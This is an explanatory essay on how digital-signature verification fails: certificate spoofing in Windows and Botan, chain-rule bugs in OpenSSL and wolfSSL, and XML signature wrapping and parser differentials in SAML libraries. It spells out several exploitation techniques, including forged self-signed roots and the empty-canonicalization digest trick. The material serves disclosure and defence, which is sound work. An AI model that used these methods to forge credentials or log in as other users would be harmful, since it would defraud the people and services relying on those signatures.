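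CISA's emergency directive *ED 20-02* (2020) gave federal civilian agencies 10 business days, until 29 January, to install that month's Windows patches. It advised them to disconnect any machine they could not patch in time from their networks.

On the day of the patch, Gruhn (2020) wrote in *January 2020 Security Updates* that Microsoft had not seen the flaw used in active attacks. CISA was not aware of any either, but it warned that others could work out the flaw from the patch. They soon did, and the first demonstration certificates appeared within hours, according to SANS Internet Storm Center.

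Some demonstrations were similar to the court-order case. Crowe's *A Look at CurveBall CryptoAPI Spoofing Vulnerability* describes how the security researcher Benjamin Delpy used the flaw to spoof digitally signed emails and to sign macros, small programs inside Microsoft Word documents.

According to NIST's vulnerability database, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog on 3 November 2021. GCVE's *CVE-2020-0601* (2020) reproduces the entry, which lists use by ransomware groups as "unknown" and names no attacker, victim or date of attack. CISA therefore had reason to believe by then that someone had used the flaw, but the entry doesn't show how often or for what purpose. It doesn't contradict Microsoft's statement, which covered only what the company had seen by the day of the patch.

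The NSA wanted to limit the damage to confidence in certificates. Ziring, technical director of its Cybersecurity Directorate, wrote in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday* that the technology and the standards were sound and that only one implementation needed repair. He was right that nobody had broken the cryptography, but a mistake similar to the one in Windows turned up in an unrelated library in 2026.

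### A copied name in Botan

Botan is a cryptography library written in C++. Version 3.11.0 had a flaw, CVE-2026-34580, in a function called certificate_known(). OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) calls the name misleading because the function didn't check whether the verifier's trusted store held the certificate in question. It only looked for a stored certificate with the same subject name and, if there was one, the same key identifier.

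A key identifier is a short label that helps software find the right certificate when an authority has several keys, but it proves nothing about the key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49* (2026), which disclosed the flaw, points out that whoever creates a certificate can choose both the name and the identifier. It also quotes the X.509 rules, which describe the identifier as an aid to building chains and do not require verifiers to check that it matches. If a forger left the identifier out, Botan compared only the names.

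The certificate_known() function became dangerous in version 3.11.0, when Botan's developers extended the code that builds certificate chains. The new code relied on the function returning "true" only for identical certificates. It called the function on the signer's own certificate, the first in the chain. If the function returned "true", Botan treated that certificate as a trusted root and stopped searching.

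A forger could therefore make a certificate with a trusted root's name and his own key, and sign it with that key. Botan would build a chain consisting of this one certificate. The later checks still ran, but they had nothing genuine to work with:

- Botan checked the certificate's signature with the key in the same certificate, so it passed.
- It skipped the test of whether the issuer had permission to issue certificates, because it took the certificate for a trusted root.
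- It checked revocation for every certificate except the root, which in a chain of one meant none.
- It did not apply any limits that the real root placed on names, because it never loaded the real root into the chain.

When Botan checked a website, it also compared the site's address with the one in the certificate, but the forger had written that address too. According to Anthropic, Botan never used the real root's public key.

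This forgery is easier than the one in Windows. The forger has to copy a name but doesn't have to match a public key, so he needs no special curve parameters. The forgery also works against roots with RSA keys, which CurveBall did not affect.

Anthropic's Claude model found the flaw, and a researcher at the company confirmed it with a small experiment. He created a test root and a forged certificate with the same name and key identifier but a different key. He then gave both to Botan's checking tool and to OpenSSL, telling each to trust the test root. Botan's tool reported that the forged certificate passed validation. OpenSSL rejected it because it was self-signed and did not lead to the trusted root.

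As a control, the researcher also gave Botan a certificate with an unrelated name, and Botan correctly rejected it. This shows that Botan's tool was not accepting every certificate. Together with the source code, the result leaves little doubt that the copied name caused the false acceptance.

In the court-order example, the forged certificate must have the subject name of the judiciary's root, so it can't also have that of the clerk's office. If the agency's tool checks only whether the signature leads back to a trusted root, it will accept the forged order, but if it also checks who signed, it may detect that the wrong office appears to have signed. Forging a website certificate doesn't have this limit, because the site's address goes in a separate field that the forger can fill in freely.

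Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.3 and 9.1 out of 10 for the flaw under two versions of the standard scoring system. Anthropic reported it to Botan's maintainer on 27 March 2026, and Botan released a repaired version, 3.11.1, ten days later. OSV lists 3.11.0 as the only affected release. Debian's *CVE-2026-34580* notes that this release never entered the unstable branch, where new packages first appear in that Linux system, so Debian users were not affected.

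### Finding a root and proving that it is the same one

Windows and Botan both treated two certificates as the same after comparing only part of them, so a forger could choose the rest. Windows compared public keys without checking the parameters, and Botan compared names without checking the keys.

Cooper and colleagues' X.509 rules list the information a verifier should have about a trusted root: its name, the type of its key, the key itself and any parameters the key needs. The verifier takes these values from its own trusted copy and uses them to check the first certificate below the root. A verifier that follows this procedure does not need to rely on a root that arrives with the document.

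A partial comparison is still useful for finding a candidate root. A computer may hold hundreds of trusted roots, and looking one up by its name or by a hash of its key is much faster than trying the signature against each. However, a successful lookup does not prove that the certificate being checked is identical to the root it found. Botan's lookup returned the genuine root, but certificate_known() checked only that there was a result and then discarded it.

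This kind of mistake remained elsewhere in CryptoAPI after Microsoft's 2020 patch. Akamai's *Exploiting a Critical Spoofing Vulnerability in Windows CryptoAPI* describes a later flaw, CVE-2022-34689, which the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported to Microsoft. Windows looked up cached certificates by a value based on MD5, on the assumption that no two certificates could share the same value. That assumption was wrong, because by 2009 researchers had shown how to produce different inputs with the same MD5 digest. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2022 and announced it that October.

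There are two ways to repair a partial comparison. The verifier can compare the two certificates in full, or it can replace the received certificate in the chain with its own stored copy. Anthropic suggested both for Botan, and either would have stopped the forgery.

Using the stored copy is generally the better choice. The verifier takes the name, key and parameters from a source the forger cannot change, so security does not depend on the programmer remembering to compare every field. The repair for RSA padding is similar, in that the verifier builds the correct block itself instead of parsing the forger's. A full comparison can also be too strict. If an authority reissues its root with the same name and key but a later expiry date, the new certificate fails the comparison, even though signatures made with the key still verify against the stored copy.

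## Reading certificates and applying the chain rules

A verifier that has matched the root still has to check every certificate between that root and the signer. In the court-order example, these are the certificates of the judicial authority and the clerk's office. Both arrive with the order, so a forger can replace either. The rules for checking them come from RFC 5280, the X.509 standard by Cooper and colleagues. A verifier can go wrong by leaving out a rule or misreading the field that a rule depends on.

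### How a certificate is encoded

The standard describes certificates in ASN.1, a notation also used in RSA padding. An ASN.1 description lists the fields, their order and the type of each. A separate set of rules determines how the field values are encoded as bytes. Certificates use the Distinguished Encoding Rules (DER), which allow only one encoding of any content, so everyone who hashes the same certificate gets the same digest.

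DER writes each item as a type, a length and the contents. The number 3 looks like this:

02 01 03

Here 02 means "whole number", 01 means the contents take up one byte, and 03 is the value. A length up to 127 fits in a single byte. For a longer length, the first length byte gives the number of length bytes that follow. An item can contain a series of other items, and a certificate is one item containing three others: the statement that the authority signed, the name of the signature algorithm, and the signature.

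The signed statement contains the names, dates and public key, followed by a series of extensions. One of these, called basic constraints, records whether the certificate's holder is an authority. In the judicial authority's certificate its contents are five bytes:

30 03 01 01 FF

This is a group (30) of three bytes, containing a true-or-false item (01) of one byte with the value "true" (FF). The clerk's certificate has an empty group or no such extension, because the standard sets the default to "false". A verifier that finds no value must therefore treat the clerk's office as unable to issue certificates.

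### The rules for each link

The verifier begins with the name and key of the trusted root and works down towards the signer. At each certificate it confirms that:

1. the key from the level above verifies the signature on the certificate;
2. the current time falls within the validity period;
3. the certificate's issuer has not revoked it;
4. the issuer's name matches the name of the holder above;
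5. the holder's names fall within any limits that certificates higher up impose, such as a rule that they must end in the judiciary's internet domain;
6. the holder is an authority, if the certificate has another one below it;
7. the chain is no longer than the certificates above permit;
8. the verifier understands every extension that the issuer marked as critical.

It then takes the name and key from this certificate and uses them to check the next.

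The verifier enforces the limit on chain length with a countdown. It starts with the number of certificates in the chain and subtracts one at each step. If an authority's certificate contains a lower limit, the count drops to that limit. A limit of 0 for the judicial authority would let it certify clerks' offices but no further authorities. Certificates that an authority issues to itself, for example when it changes keys, don't reduce the count.

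The rule on critical extensions lets issuers add new restrictions later, because an old verifier must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical extension. It may ignore an unfamiliar extension that isn't marked critical.

### Ordinary certificates that could issue others

Suppose a lawyer has a certificate from the judicial authority for signing his court filings. He makes a new key pair, writes a certificate that ties the new key to the clerk's office, and signs it with his own key. The chain he sends has three certificates: the authority's, his own and the false one. All the signatures are correct, the names link up and nothing has expired. Software can catch the forgery only by checking whether the lawyer's certificate authorizes him to issue others, unless the judiciary also limited the chain's length.

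Internet Explorer did not apply that rule. In 2002, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike disclosed that the owner of an ordinary website certificate could issue a certificate for any other site, and the browser would accept it. Apple fixed the same flaw in iOS, the iPhone's operating system, in 2011.

OpenSSL did check whether certificates had authority to issue others, but changes to the surrounding code disabled this check twice. The first flaw, CVE-2015-1793, came with a feature for finding alternative chains. If the sender's certificates did not lead to a trusted root, OpenSSL dropped some from the top of the chain and looked for another path to a trusted root. It kept a count of the certificates that came from the sender and tested only that many for authority to issue. Dropping certificates could lower this count too far, which left one of the sender's remaining certificates untested.

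The second flaw, CVE-2021-3450, affected only programs that had turned on OpenSSL's strict mode, which adds optional checks. The developers had extended this mode to reject certificates with explicit curve parameters, the kind that made CurveBall possible. The new check stored its result in the same variable as an earlier check on authority to issue certificates. If a certificate failed the earlier check but had an acceptable curve, the second result overwrote the first and the certificate passed. Many programs in strict mode were still protected, because OpenSSL repeats the authority check when a program specifies what the certificate is for, and OpenSSL's ordinary code for encrypted connections specifies this by default.

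Strict mode had been the safer setting a few years earlier. Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi (2018), in *Systematic Parsing of X.509*, tested seven widely used libraries with a self-contradictory certificate. Its "key usage" field permitted the holder to sign certificates, but it had no basic constraints, so the holder was not an authority. They used that certificate's key to sign a false certificate for PayPal's website. OpenSSL and BoringSSL, Google's version of it, accepted the chain by default, and the other five rejected it. The OpenSSL release they tested already contained the 2015 repair, but it rejected this chain only in strict mode.

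Barenghi and colleagues found 1,369 certificates with this contradiction in use on the internet, and thought that the owners could probably carry out the same attack. However, the owners probably lacked a chain to a root that OpenSSL trusted, because Barenghi and colleagues list the faults in every malformed certificate whose full chain OpenSSL accepted, and this contradiction is not among them. The test still proves that the two libraries had the flaw.

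### A signature that wolfSSL skipped

*CVE-2026-5501 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in how wolfSSL handled a chain in which a trusted root had properly signed an intermediate certificate whose holder was not a certificate authority. wolfSSL detected this problem, but instead of rejecting the chain, it took a code path that skipped the signature check on the last certificate and then reported success.

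In the example above, the lawyer at least had to sign the false certificate with his own key. Here the signature can be any string of bytes, so the forger needs only a copy of the lawyer's certificate, which the lawyer sends out with every filing he signs.

The flaw was in a set of functions that imitate OpenSSL's, so that programs written for OpenSSL can switch to wolfSSL. NVD notes that these programs include versions of the web servers nginx and HAProxy built with wolfSSL. The flaw did not affect the library's own code for encrypted connections. wolfSSL rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10.

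wolfSSL's first repair, in version 5.9.1, fixed only part of the problem. OpenSSL lets a calling program supply a callback, a function the library runs whenever it finds an error. The callback can tell the library to continue, which lets programmers collect all the errors in a chain before deciding what to do. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL* reports that version 5.9.1 still skipped the signature check when such a callback was in place. Anthropic's Claude model found the flaw, and the security firm Calif confirmed it by giving both libraries the same chain and callback.

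Both libraries returned success, as they should when the callback overrides every error. But OpenSSL had reported three errors to the callback, including the false signature, while wolfSSL had reported only that the intermediate certificate was not an authority. A program that overrode that error had no way to detect the false signature. wolfSSL released a patch on 7 May 2026, and Anthropic published the details two weeks later.

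Calif's proposed repair checks the signature even after an earlier error. The same principle would have prevented CVE-2021-3450. If a verifier runs each check separately and accepts the chain only when all of them pass, a skipped branch or an overwritten result can't turn a failure into a success.

### Names that two programs read differently

A verifier can apply every rule and still go wrong if it misreads a name. DER stores the length of a name before the name itself, so the name can contain any byte, including zero (the null character). Programs written in C usually treat a null as the end of the text and ignore the rest.

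In 2009, Marlinspike and another researcher, Dan Kaminsky, showed how forgers could exploit the difference. Suppose a forger owns the domain forger.example and requests a certificate for this name, where [null] stands for the null character:

court.example[null].forger.example

The certification authority reads the whole name as an address within forger.example. It asks that domain's owner, the forger, to confirm the request, then issues the certificate. A browser that stops at the null character reads the name as court.example and accepts the forger's website as the court's.

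The resulting certificate is genuine, with a correct signature and an unbroken chain. The fault is a parser differential, in which two programs read the same bytes as different content. The authority can prevent it by refusing names that contain a null, or the browser can prevent it by comparing the full length of the name.

Repeated fields create the same danger. A certificate might contain two basic constraints extensions, one with the value "true" and one with "false". The standard forbids this, but Barenghi and colleagues point out that a program that doesn't enforce the ban may read either one. One verifier could then treat the holder as a certificate authority and accept the certificates it issues, while another would not.

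### Why certificates are hard to parse

A more recent flaw, CVE-2025-12816, was in node-forge, a cryptographic library for JavaScript. The library compared the incoming data with a template that marked some fields as optional. If an optional field was present but malformed, node-forge could treat it as missing and read its contents as the next required field. In password-protected key files, the field treated as missing could be the one holding the integrity check, and the library would then skip the check.

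Programmers in other fields avoid many such errors by writing a grammar, a precise set of rules for valid input, and having a tool generate the parser from it. According to Barenghi and colleagues, nobody had done this for X.509 certificates, and all existing libraries used handwritten parsers. They identified several obstacles to doing so.

- The standard lets anyone define new algorithms and extensions with contents of any structure, and describe the rules in ordinary prose. No parser can be certain of deciding whether such contents are valid.
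- Some fields must match, such as the two that name the signature algorithm, and the grammars that tools handle efficiently cannot express the rule that two stretches of any length must be identical.
- Extensions can appear in any order but never twice. With 17 standard extensions, a grammar that enforces this needs more than 2^17, or 131,072, rules.
- The standard declares the signature to be a plain string of bits, yet an ECDSA signature has an internal structure, the pair r and s. A program can treat the same field either way.

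Barenghi and colleagues avoided these obstacles by narrowing the task. Their grammar accepts only algorithms that the standards fully describe, and it checks only the length and label of non-standard extensions. They wrote short pieces of code by hand to compare matching fields and look for duplicates, since a person can review these far more easily than a whole parser, and used a tool to generate the rest.

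They then ran the parser on 10,999,727 certificates that an internet scan had collected from web servers on 17 December 2016. It found that 2,361,664 of them (21.5%) were malformed. They also gave the certificates to the seven libraries, which rarely flagged any as malformed. Bouncy Castle, a library common in Android apps, flagged the most, 5,795, and Apple's library flagged none. The libraries rejected many others for unrelated reasons, such as an unknown issuer.

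The number of malformed certificates the libraries accepted depends on the method of counting. A library returns one result for a whole chain, so an error in a certificate higher up can hide whether the library would accept the one below. Barenghi and colleagues therefore also tested each chain without its last certificate. If the error stayed the same, they attributed it to the certificates above and counted the last one as accepted. By this measure, the libraries accepted between 631,940 (OpenSSL) and 1,156,656 (GnuTLS) malformed certificates, or 5.7% to 10.5% of the whole collection. Counting only chains that a library accepted in full lowers the range to between 478,681 and 711,663. The lower range better reflects the risk to users, because a program that rejects the chain does not connect.

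Another caution about the 21.5% figure is that many of the faults were harmless. Two of the four most common were missing key identifiers, which only help in finding certificates. In their standard, Cooper and colleagues require issuers to include these identifiers but recommend that verifiers not test for this kind of conformity when checking a chain. A library that accepted certificates without them was therefore following the standard's advice.

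Malformed names are harder to excuse. By the first method of counting, all seven libraries accepted the same 468,052 malformed certificates, and 341,348 of these had a badly formed domain name, web address or email address. Barenghi and colleagues did not try to exploit them, but two programs are most likely to read a certificate differently when a name in it is badly formed, as happened with the null character. Some of the other faults suggest careless handling of lengths. In a few certificates, the number 3 appeared as 02 01 03 00, with a stray null after the last byte, apparently because a program applied C's way of ending text to DER.

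The new parser caught every formatting error that any of the seven libraries reported, and it took less than 10 milliseconds for the vast majority of certificates. False rejections are therefore a bigger obstacle to strict parsing than speed. A browser that had adopted this parser in 2016 would have rejected about a fifth of the certificates on the web, including 23,427 only because they used an algorithm outside the grammar. The agency in the court-order example can more easily be strict, since it deals with one judiciary and can ask it to correct its certificates.

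### When the revocation server does not answer

A verifier can apply most of the chain rules with the certificates, the trusted root and a clock. To check for revocation, it also needs a recent list of revoked certificates from the authority or a reply from a status server. If it can get neither, it can't determine whether the certificate has been revoked, but it still has to return a result to the calling program.

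One option is to accept the certificate anyway, which programmers call soft fail. Web browsers have mostly done this, because otherwise a fault at one authority's server could block every website that uses its certificates. Soft fail works well enough when the outage is an accident. But suppose a thief has stolen the clerk's private key and the authority has revoked the certificate. If he can interfere with the agency's network, he can block the query, and the verifier will accept his forged order. The check still stops thieves who can't interfere with the network.

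The opposite option, hard fail, is to reject the certificate whenever its status is unknown. This closes the gap but causes false rejections. If the agency receives 2,000 orders a year and the server is unreachable 1% of the time, about 20 orders will arrive during an outage, nearly all of them genuine. Hard fail also lets anyone who can knock the server offline stop lawful orders.

With downloaded lists, the verifier has to make the choice less often. Each list states when it was issued and when the next one is due by, so a verifier can keep a copy and use it during an outage. An attacker can't remove an entry, because the authority signed the list, but can block a newer list from arriving. The verifier has no evidence of this until the next list is due, and then it has to make the same choice as before.

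In some cases of doubt, Cooper and colleagues don't let a verifier assume that a certificate is still good. If a revocation list contains a critical extension that the verifier can't process, the verifier must not use that list to determine a certificate's status. One such extension can mark a list as covering only some certificates. A verifier that doesn't support it must treat the status of any certificate missing from the list as "unknown" or find another list.

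The calling program can use that answer if the verifier passes it on, for instance as the INDETERMINATE result in ETSI's draft. A browser has to decide at once whether to load a page, but the agency's AI system can usually hold an order for a few hours and try again, and the delay normally does less harm than a wrongful release. The court can also attach a recent signed statement of the certificate's status to the order, so that the agency doesn't have to query for it.

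Revocation remains useful even after a false acceptance. A revocation list can include the date when the authority believes the key was compromised, which may be before the revocation date. The agency can then look up the orders it carried out after the date of compromise and ask the court which were genuine.

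## Finding what was signed in an XML document

In step 2 of the court-order example, the verifier finds the signed part of the file. This is easy in a certificate, where the signed statement always comes first, but in an XML document the signed part can be almost anywhere. If the verifier checks one part and the calling program reads another, a forger can use the court's genuine signature to get the agency to carry out his own order.

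XML is a text format that labels each piece of data with a named tag. XML signatures matter mostly because of single sign-on, which lets people use many websites with one login. In SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a common standard for single sign-on, an employee logs in at an identity provider, such as her employer's login server. The provider signs a short statement, called an assertion, that gives her username, and her browser passes it to the website. She could change the username before it reaches the website, so the website depends on the signature to detect changes.

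*The Forger's Art* (Forshaw, 2013) lists other uses of XML signatures, including Microsoft Office documents and Visa's checks on online card payments. Governments rely on XML signatures too. The SAML software that Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues tested for *On Breaking SAML* in the years before 2012 ran Danish e-government portals and was part of the development kit for Switzerland's electronic identity card. ETSI's XAdES, a European format for signed official documents, also builds on XML signatures.

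The agency could therefore encounter them if the court sends its orders as signed XML, or if clerks log in to the agency's portal through SAML. In the second case, a forger who can fake a clerk's login can submit orders as that clerk.

### How an XML signature is built

An XML document is a tree of elements. Each element has a name, may have attributes such as an id, and may contain text or more elements. In simplified form, a signed order looks like this:

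```
Message
    Order (id: A)
        Release file 4471 to Ms Lee
    Signature
        Signed block
            Reference to: A
            Digest of A
        Signature value
```

The court first computes the order's digest and writes it into the signed block, along with a reference to the element whose id is A. It then signs this block with its private key and stores the result as the signature value. The signature therefore covers the order only indirectly, through the digest in the block.

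The verifier makes two checks. In the signature check, it uses the court's public key to test the signature value against the signed block. In the digest check, it finds the element with the id A, computes its digest, and compares the result with the digest in the signed block. Both checks must pass, and both must use the same signed block.

A signature can also sit inside the element it signs, as SAML requires. A digest can't cover itself, so the verifier removes the signature from the element before hashing the rest. Somorovsky and colleagues contrast this with older formats such as PKCS#7 and OpenPGP, which compute one hash of the whole document and append the signature.

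Before hashing anything, both sides must agree on the exact bytes. These two tags mean the same in XML:

`<order court="North" id="A">`

`<order id='A'   court='North'>`

The bytes differ, so the digests would differ. Canonicalization solves this by rewriting the document into one standard byte form before hashing. *CVE-2025-54419* (Trojanowska-Korepta, 2026) explains the main rules, which put attributes in a fixed order, drop redundant declarations and encode all characters the same way. Most SAML software also leaves out comments, which are notes that can appear anywhere in the text. Certificates don't need canonicalization because DER allows only one encoding of the same data.

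W3C, the consortium that publishes the standard, warns much as NIST does that following it is not enough to make an application secure.

### Signature wrapping

The reference in the signed block identifies the order by its id rather than its position. It was designed this way so that when several organisations handle a business document in turn, each can copy a signed element into a new document without breaking the signature.

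McIntosh and Austel (2005), in *XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures*, showed how a forger could abuse this. They used the example of a paid service that returns stock prices to customers who sign their requests. An adversary takes a signed request for one company's price, moves it to a part of the message that the service ignores, and puts a request for a different company in its place. Applied to the court order, the result looks like this:

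```
Message
    Order (id: B)                        <- the AI system reads this
        Release file 9032 to Mr Black
    Attachment
        Order (id: A)                    <- the verifier checks this
            Release file 4471 to Ms Lee
    Signature
        (unchanged, still refers to A)
```

The verifier looks for the element with the id A, finds it inside the attachment, and computes the correct digest. The signature value is also correct, and the certificates are the court's. The verifier reports "valid", and the AI system's tool then reads the forged order, which is in the usual place. This attack, called signature wrapping, requires one genuine signed order, so any lawyer who has received one has the material for it.

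McIntosh and Austel's first remedy is a stricter rule for the receiver. The signed element must be the one the application will process, and a signed order elsewhere in the message is not enough.

This works for elements that must be present, but optional ones are harder to protect. Suppose the court signs the order and, separately, an optional restriction allowing Ms Lee to read the file only on the agency's premises. A forger moves the restriction into an attachment. The order is still in its place with a valid signature, but the agency's tool finds no restriction in the usual place, so it treats the order as unrestricted.

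To prevent this, the court can refer to the restriction by its full path in the tree instead of its id, so that verification fails if anyone moves it. McIntosh and Austel showed that even full paths can fail in web-service messages, because the format allows two containers with the same name and a forger can divide the contents between them. They did not solve the general problem, or the problem of separately signed elements whose sequence matters. The court can avoid both problems by signing a single element that contains the order and its restrictions.

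### Eleven of fourteen SAML products

Somorovsky and colleagues tested 14 major SAML products over 18 months and published the results in 2012. They assumed a weak attacker who could not read encrypted traffic or break any cryptography. He had one signed assertion, possibly long expired, which he could get by registering as an ordinary customer and logging in. Wrapping let him log in as someone else on 11 of the 14 products.

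Fairly simple rearrangements like the one above worked against ten of the 11. They included the business software company Salesforce and an IBM device that companies bought to filter XML messages. Three products signed the whole message instead of only the assertion, but they failed as well, because a forger could place the entire genuine message inside a new one.

The eleventh, OpenSAML, had two good defences. It compared the id of the signed element with the id of the assertion it was about to use, and it rejected messages in which two elements had the same id. But it relied on another library, Xerces, to find duplicates, and a bug kept Xerces from properly checking ids inside the elements that SAML reserves for extensions, so a forger could hide a duplicate there. When two elements shared an id, the C++ version of OpenSAML picked the first and the Java version picked the last.

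A twelfth product, OpenAthens, resisted wrapping, but its Java version skipped the signature check if a forger deleted the signature. Only Microsoft's product, which the researchers tested in SharePoint 2010, and SimpleSAMLphp passed every test.

Somorovsky and colleagues trace the pattern to how programmers divide the work. One module checks the signature and another reads the assertion, and the first usually passes the second only a "true" or "false". The second module then has to find the assertion again by its own method, in a document the attacker has arranged.

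Salesforce's first repair shows how hard it is to judge a defence by hand. The company began rejecting any message with more than one assertion. The researchers tried to bypass this check manually, failed, and considered the product secure. A few months later, an automated tool they had since written found another hiding place within the message. Salesforce then added a further defence, which stopped all the researchers' attacks.

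Two years after *On Breaking SAML*, *Verification of SAML Tokens* (2014) reported that 11 of 22 implementations were still vulnerable to wrapping. That share is lower than in 2012, but the two studies tested different sets of products, so the figures don't prove that SAML software in general had improved.

### Two parsers and two signatures in ruby-saml

OneLogin's SAML toolkits were among the weakest products in the 2012 tests, where every variant of the wrapping attack on signed assertions worked against them. More signature verification flaws were disclosed in the Ruby toolkit, ruby-saml, once in 2024 and twice in 2025.

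GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes the first of the two 2025 cases. GitHub, which hosts software projects, was considering ruby-saml for its own logins and invited selected researchers to attack test systems that used it. An outside researcher known as ahacker1 and a member of GitHub's security team both noticed that the library read each message with two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, and used some results from each.

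Each parser searched the message for the first signature, and in an ordinary message they found the same one. Both researchers constructed messages in which REXML found one signature and Nokogiri found another. This is a parser differential, like the one that let a null character split a website's name, but here the two parsers were in the same program.

The flaw let a forged assertion pass both checks because each check combined an item from one parser with an item from the other:

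| Check | Item from Nokogiri | Item from REXML | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Genuine signed block | Genuine signature value | Match |
| Digest check | Forged assertion | Digest the forger computed from it | Match |

The genuine signed block also contained the digest of the genuine assertion, but ruby-saml never compared the forged assertion with it. Each check was correct on its own, but the library didn't make sure that both used the same signed block. According to GitHub, taking the digest from the block it had just verified would have protected the library from this attack, even with two parsers.

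An attacker needed only one valid signature made with the identity provider's key. He could get one by logging in as an ordinary user or, in some cases, by downloading the signed technical description that the provider publishes. GitHub found that GitLab, another host for software projects, was exploitable through ruby-saml. The two flaws are CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292, and OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025) gives the first a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

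The repair took four months. GitHub received the first report on 4 November 2024 and began testing ways to block the attack. Eight days after the report, its own researcher found a second attack that made those plans useless. The maintainer postponed the obvious remedy, removing one of the parsers, because it would have broken existing programs that used the library. The repaired versions, 1.12.4 and 1.18.0, came out on 12 March 2025 with both parsers still in place.

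### An empty string with a valid digest

Version 1.12.4 rejected messages that were not well-formed or that contained a document type declaration, a preamble in which an XML document can define its own shorthand and default values. These checks stopped the reported attacks, but in December 2025 PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* showed that they had not removed the cause.

The two parsers still handled namespaces differently, the labels XML uses to distinguish elements that have the same name but come from different standards. They therefore found different signatures again, and the signature check passed. The digest check failed at first because the forged assertion now contained a false signature that the library did not remove before hashing. The forger would have had to write a digest of data that included the digest itself.

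PortSwigger's researcher got past this obstacle through canonicalization. Nokogiri uses the C library libxml2 for that step, and libxml2 fails with an error on certain unusual input. Instead of stopping, Nokogiri returned an empty string, and ruby-saml computed the digest of that string as if it were the assertion. This digest is a fixed value for any given hash function, so a forger could look it up and write it into the false signature. The digest check then passed regardless of what the assertion contained.

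The result resembles wolfSSL's empty-digest flaw, but rejecting short digests would not help here, because an empty input still produces a full-length digest. The program has to check for empty input before it hashes.

OSV's *GHSA-x4h9-gwv3-r4m4* (2025) describes a second danger. If canonicalization can also turn the signed block into an empty string, a forger can take any signature the identity provider has made over an empty string and attach it to any assertion. According to PortSwigger, a provider can make such a signature by accident when it signs an error message and its own canonicalization fails.

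PortSwigger found that the empty-string flaw affected ruby-saml 1.12.4, its PHP counterpart php-saml, and xmlseclibs, a PHP library for XML signatures. It did not affect XMLSec Library or Shibboleth's xmlsectool. The makers have since repaired the affected software:

- For ruby-saml, the safe version is 1.18.0. It came out alongside 1.12.4 in March 2025, but this flaw doesn't affect it. OSV's list of affected versions includes every earlier release.
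- Debian's *CVE-2025-66578* lists xmlseclibs 3.1.3 as vulnerable and 3.1.4 as repaired.
- php-saml had the flaw through xmlseclibs. Packagist's *PKSA-67d7-mg8j-87zx Security Advisory* puts the repairs in versions 2.21.1, 3.8.1 and 4.3.1.

An agency that promptly installed 1.12.4 in March 2025 would thus have been vulnerable again nine months later, while one that chose 1.18.0 on the same day would not. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) states that the earlier fix for the namespace differential was incomplete. Repairs can also take a long time to reach users. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025), last updated on 17 August 2026, still listed the ruby-saml package in Ubuntu 24.04 as "Needs evaluation", although it rated the flaw critical.

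Debian's entry gives a simple rule that software should treat any canonicalization error or empty output as fatal. XMLSec Library and xmlsectool were unaffected, which suggests that the rule is practical. It would have blocked the PortSwigger attack even when two parsers interpreted the document differently, but not the attacks from earlier that year, in which canonicalization worked normally.

### When the program reads something else

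In August 2026, wrapping in almost its original form turned up in Net::SAML2, a Perl library. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18092* (2026) describes how versions before 0.86 checked that a signature was valid and led to the configured certification authority, but then read the username from the first matching element anywhere in the document. An attacker with a valid assertion could insert an unsigned one ahead of it, containing a username of his choice, and the library would use that name. Checking the certificates against the trusted root gave no protection, because the signature and certificates were genuine.

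Node-SAML, a library for JavaScript servers, had a less visible flaw, CVE-2025-54419. An attacker could change how a program would read a name inside the signed assertion, without adding or moving any assertions.

Trojanowska-Korepta traces the flaw to two bugs that were harmless on their own. XML documents can contain "processing instructions", notes for the software that handles the document. During canonicalization, the library xml-crypto, which checked signatures for Node-SAML, merged the contents of these notes into the surrounding text when it should have kept them separate. Node-SAML then extracted the username with another parser, which dropped the notes.

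In her example, the attacker registers the username "fakeadmin" and logs in, so the identity provider signs an assertion with that name. Before passing it on, he marks the letters "fake" as a processing instruction. The signature check puts them back and computes the digest of "fakeadmin", which is correct. The other parser leaves them out, so the website logs him in as "admin". He can only delete letters, so he needs to register a name that contains the victim's, which many sites with open registration would allow.

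On its own, the bug in xml-crypto could have caused only false rejections, and only if an identity provider put a processing instruction in a message, which doesn't happen in practice. Version 5.1.0 of Node-SAML fixed the other half of the flaw by reading the assertion only from the content that had passed verification. This stopped the attack, even though xml-crypto still behaved the same way.

Comments make a similar attack possible even when canonicalization follows the standard exactly. SAML software normally removes comments before hashing, so adding one to a signed name doesn't change the digest. authentik's *CVE-2026-57580 / GHSA-35v6-hv2g-6992* describes how authentik, an open-source login server, used only the text before a comment in the middle of a username. An attacker who could choose his own name at the identity provider could pose as another user by picking a name that began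 with the victim's and adding a comment right after that part.

The flaw affected only servers that matched users by username or email address, which is not the default. But one successful attack gave lasting access, because authentik stored the link between the attacker's identity and the victim's account, so later logins worked without the comment. Versions 2026.5.5 and 2026.2.6 fixed the flaw.

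JSON-LD, a format that describes data as a set of linked facts, also has this weakness. Servers running Mastodon, a social network program, pass users' posts and other activities to one another, some with a signature in JSON-LD. The same facts can have different layouts, so software converts the data to a standard form before hashing, much as it does with XML.

OSV's *CVE-2026-46349* (2026) reports that an attacker could rearrange another user's validly signed activity so that Mastodon processed it differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-48028* (2026) reports a related flaw that let an attacker remove entries from a signed activity, much like McIntosh and Austel's vanishing restriction. Mastodon fixed both in versions 4.5.10, 4.4.17 and 4.3.23. The severity scores, 5.3 and 6.5, are well below those of the SAML flaws because the scorers judged the effect on data to be small. Such a flaw would deserve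 a higher score if it affected court orders in the same format, since removing one entry could turn a limited release into an unlimited one.

### Repairing the libraries or leaving the format

The argument for repair is that secure designs have long existed. SimpleSAMLphp, one of the two products that passed every test in 2012, first extracts each assertion into a separate tree. It then confirms that the signature covers that whole tree, checks the signature there, and reads the username from the same tree, so an unsigned assertion elsewhere in the message can't affect the result.

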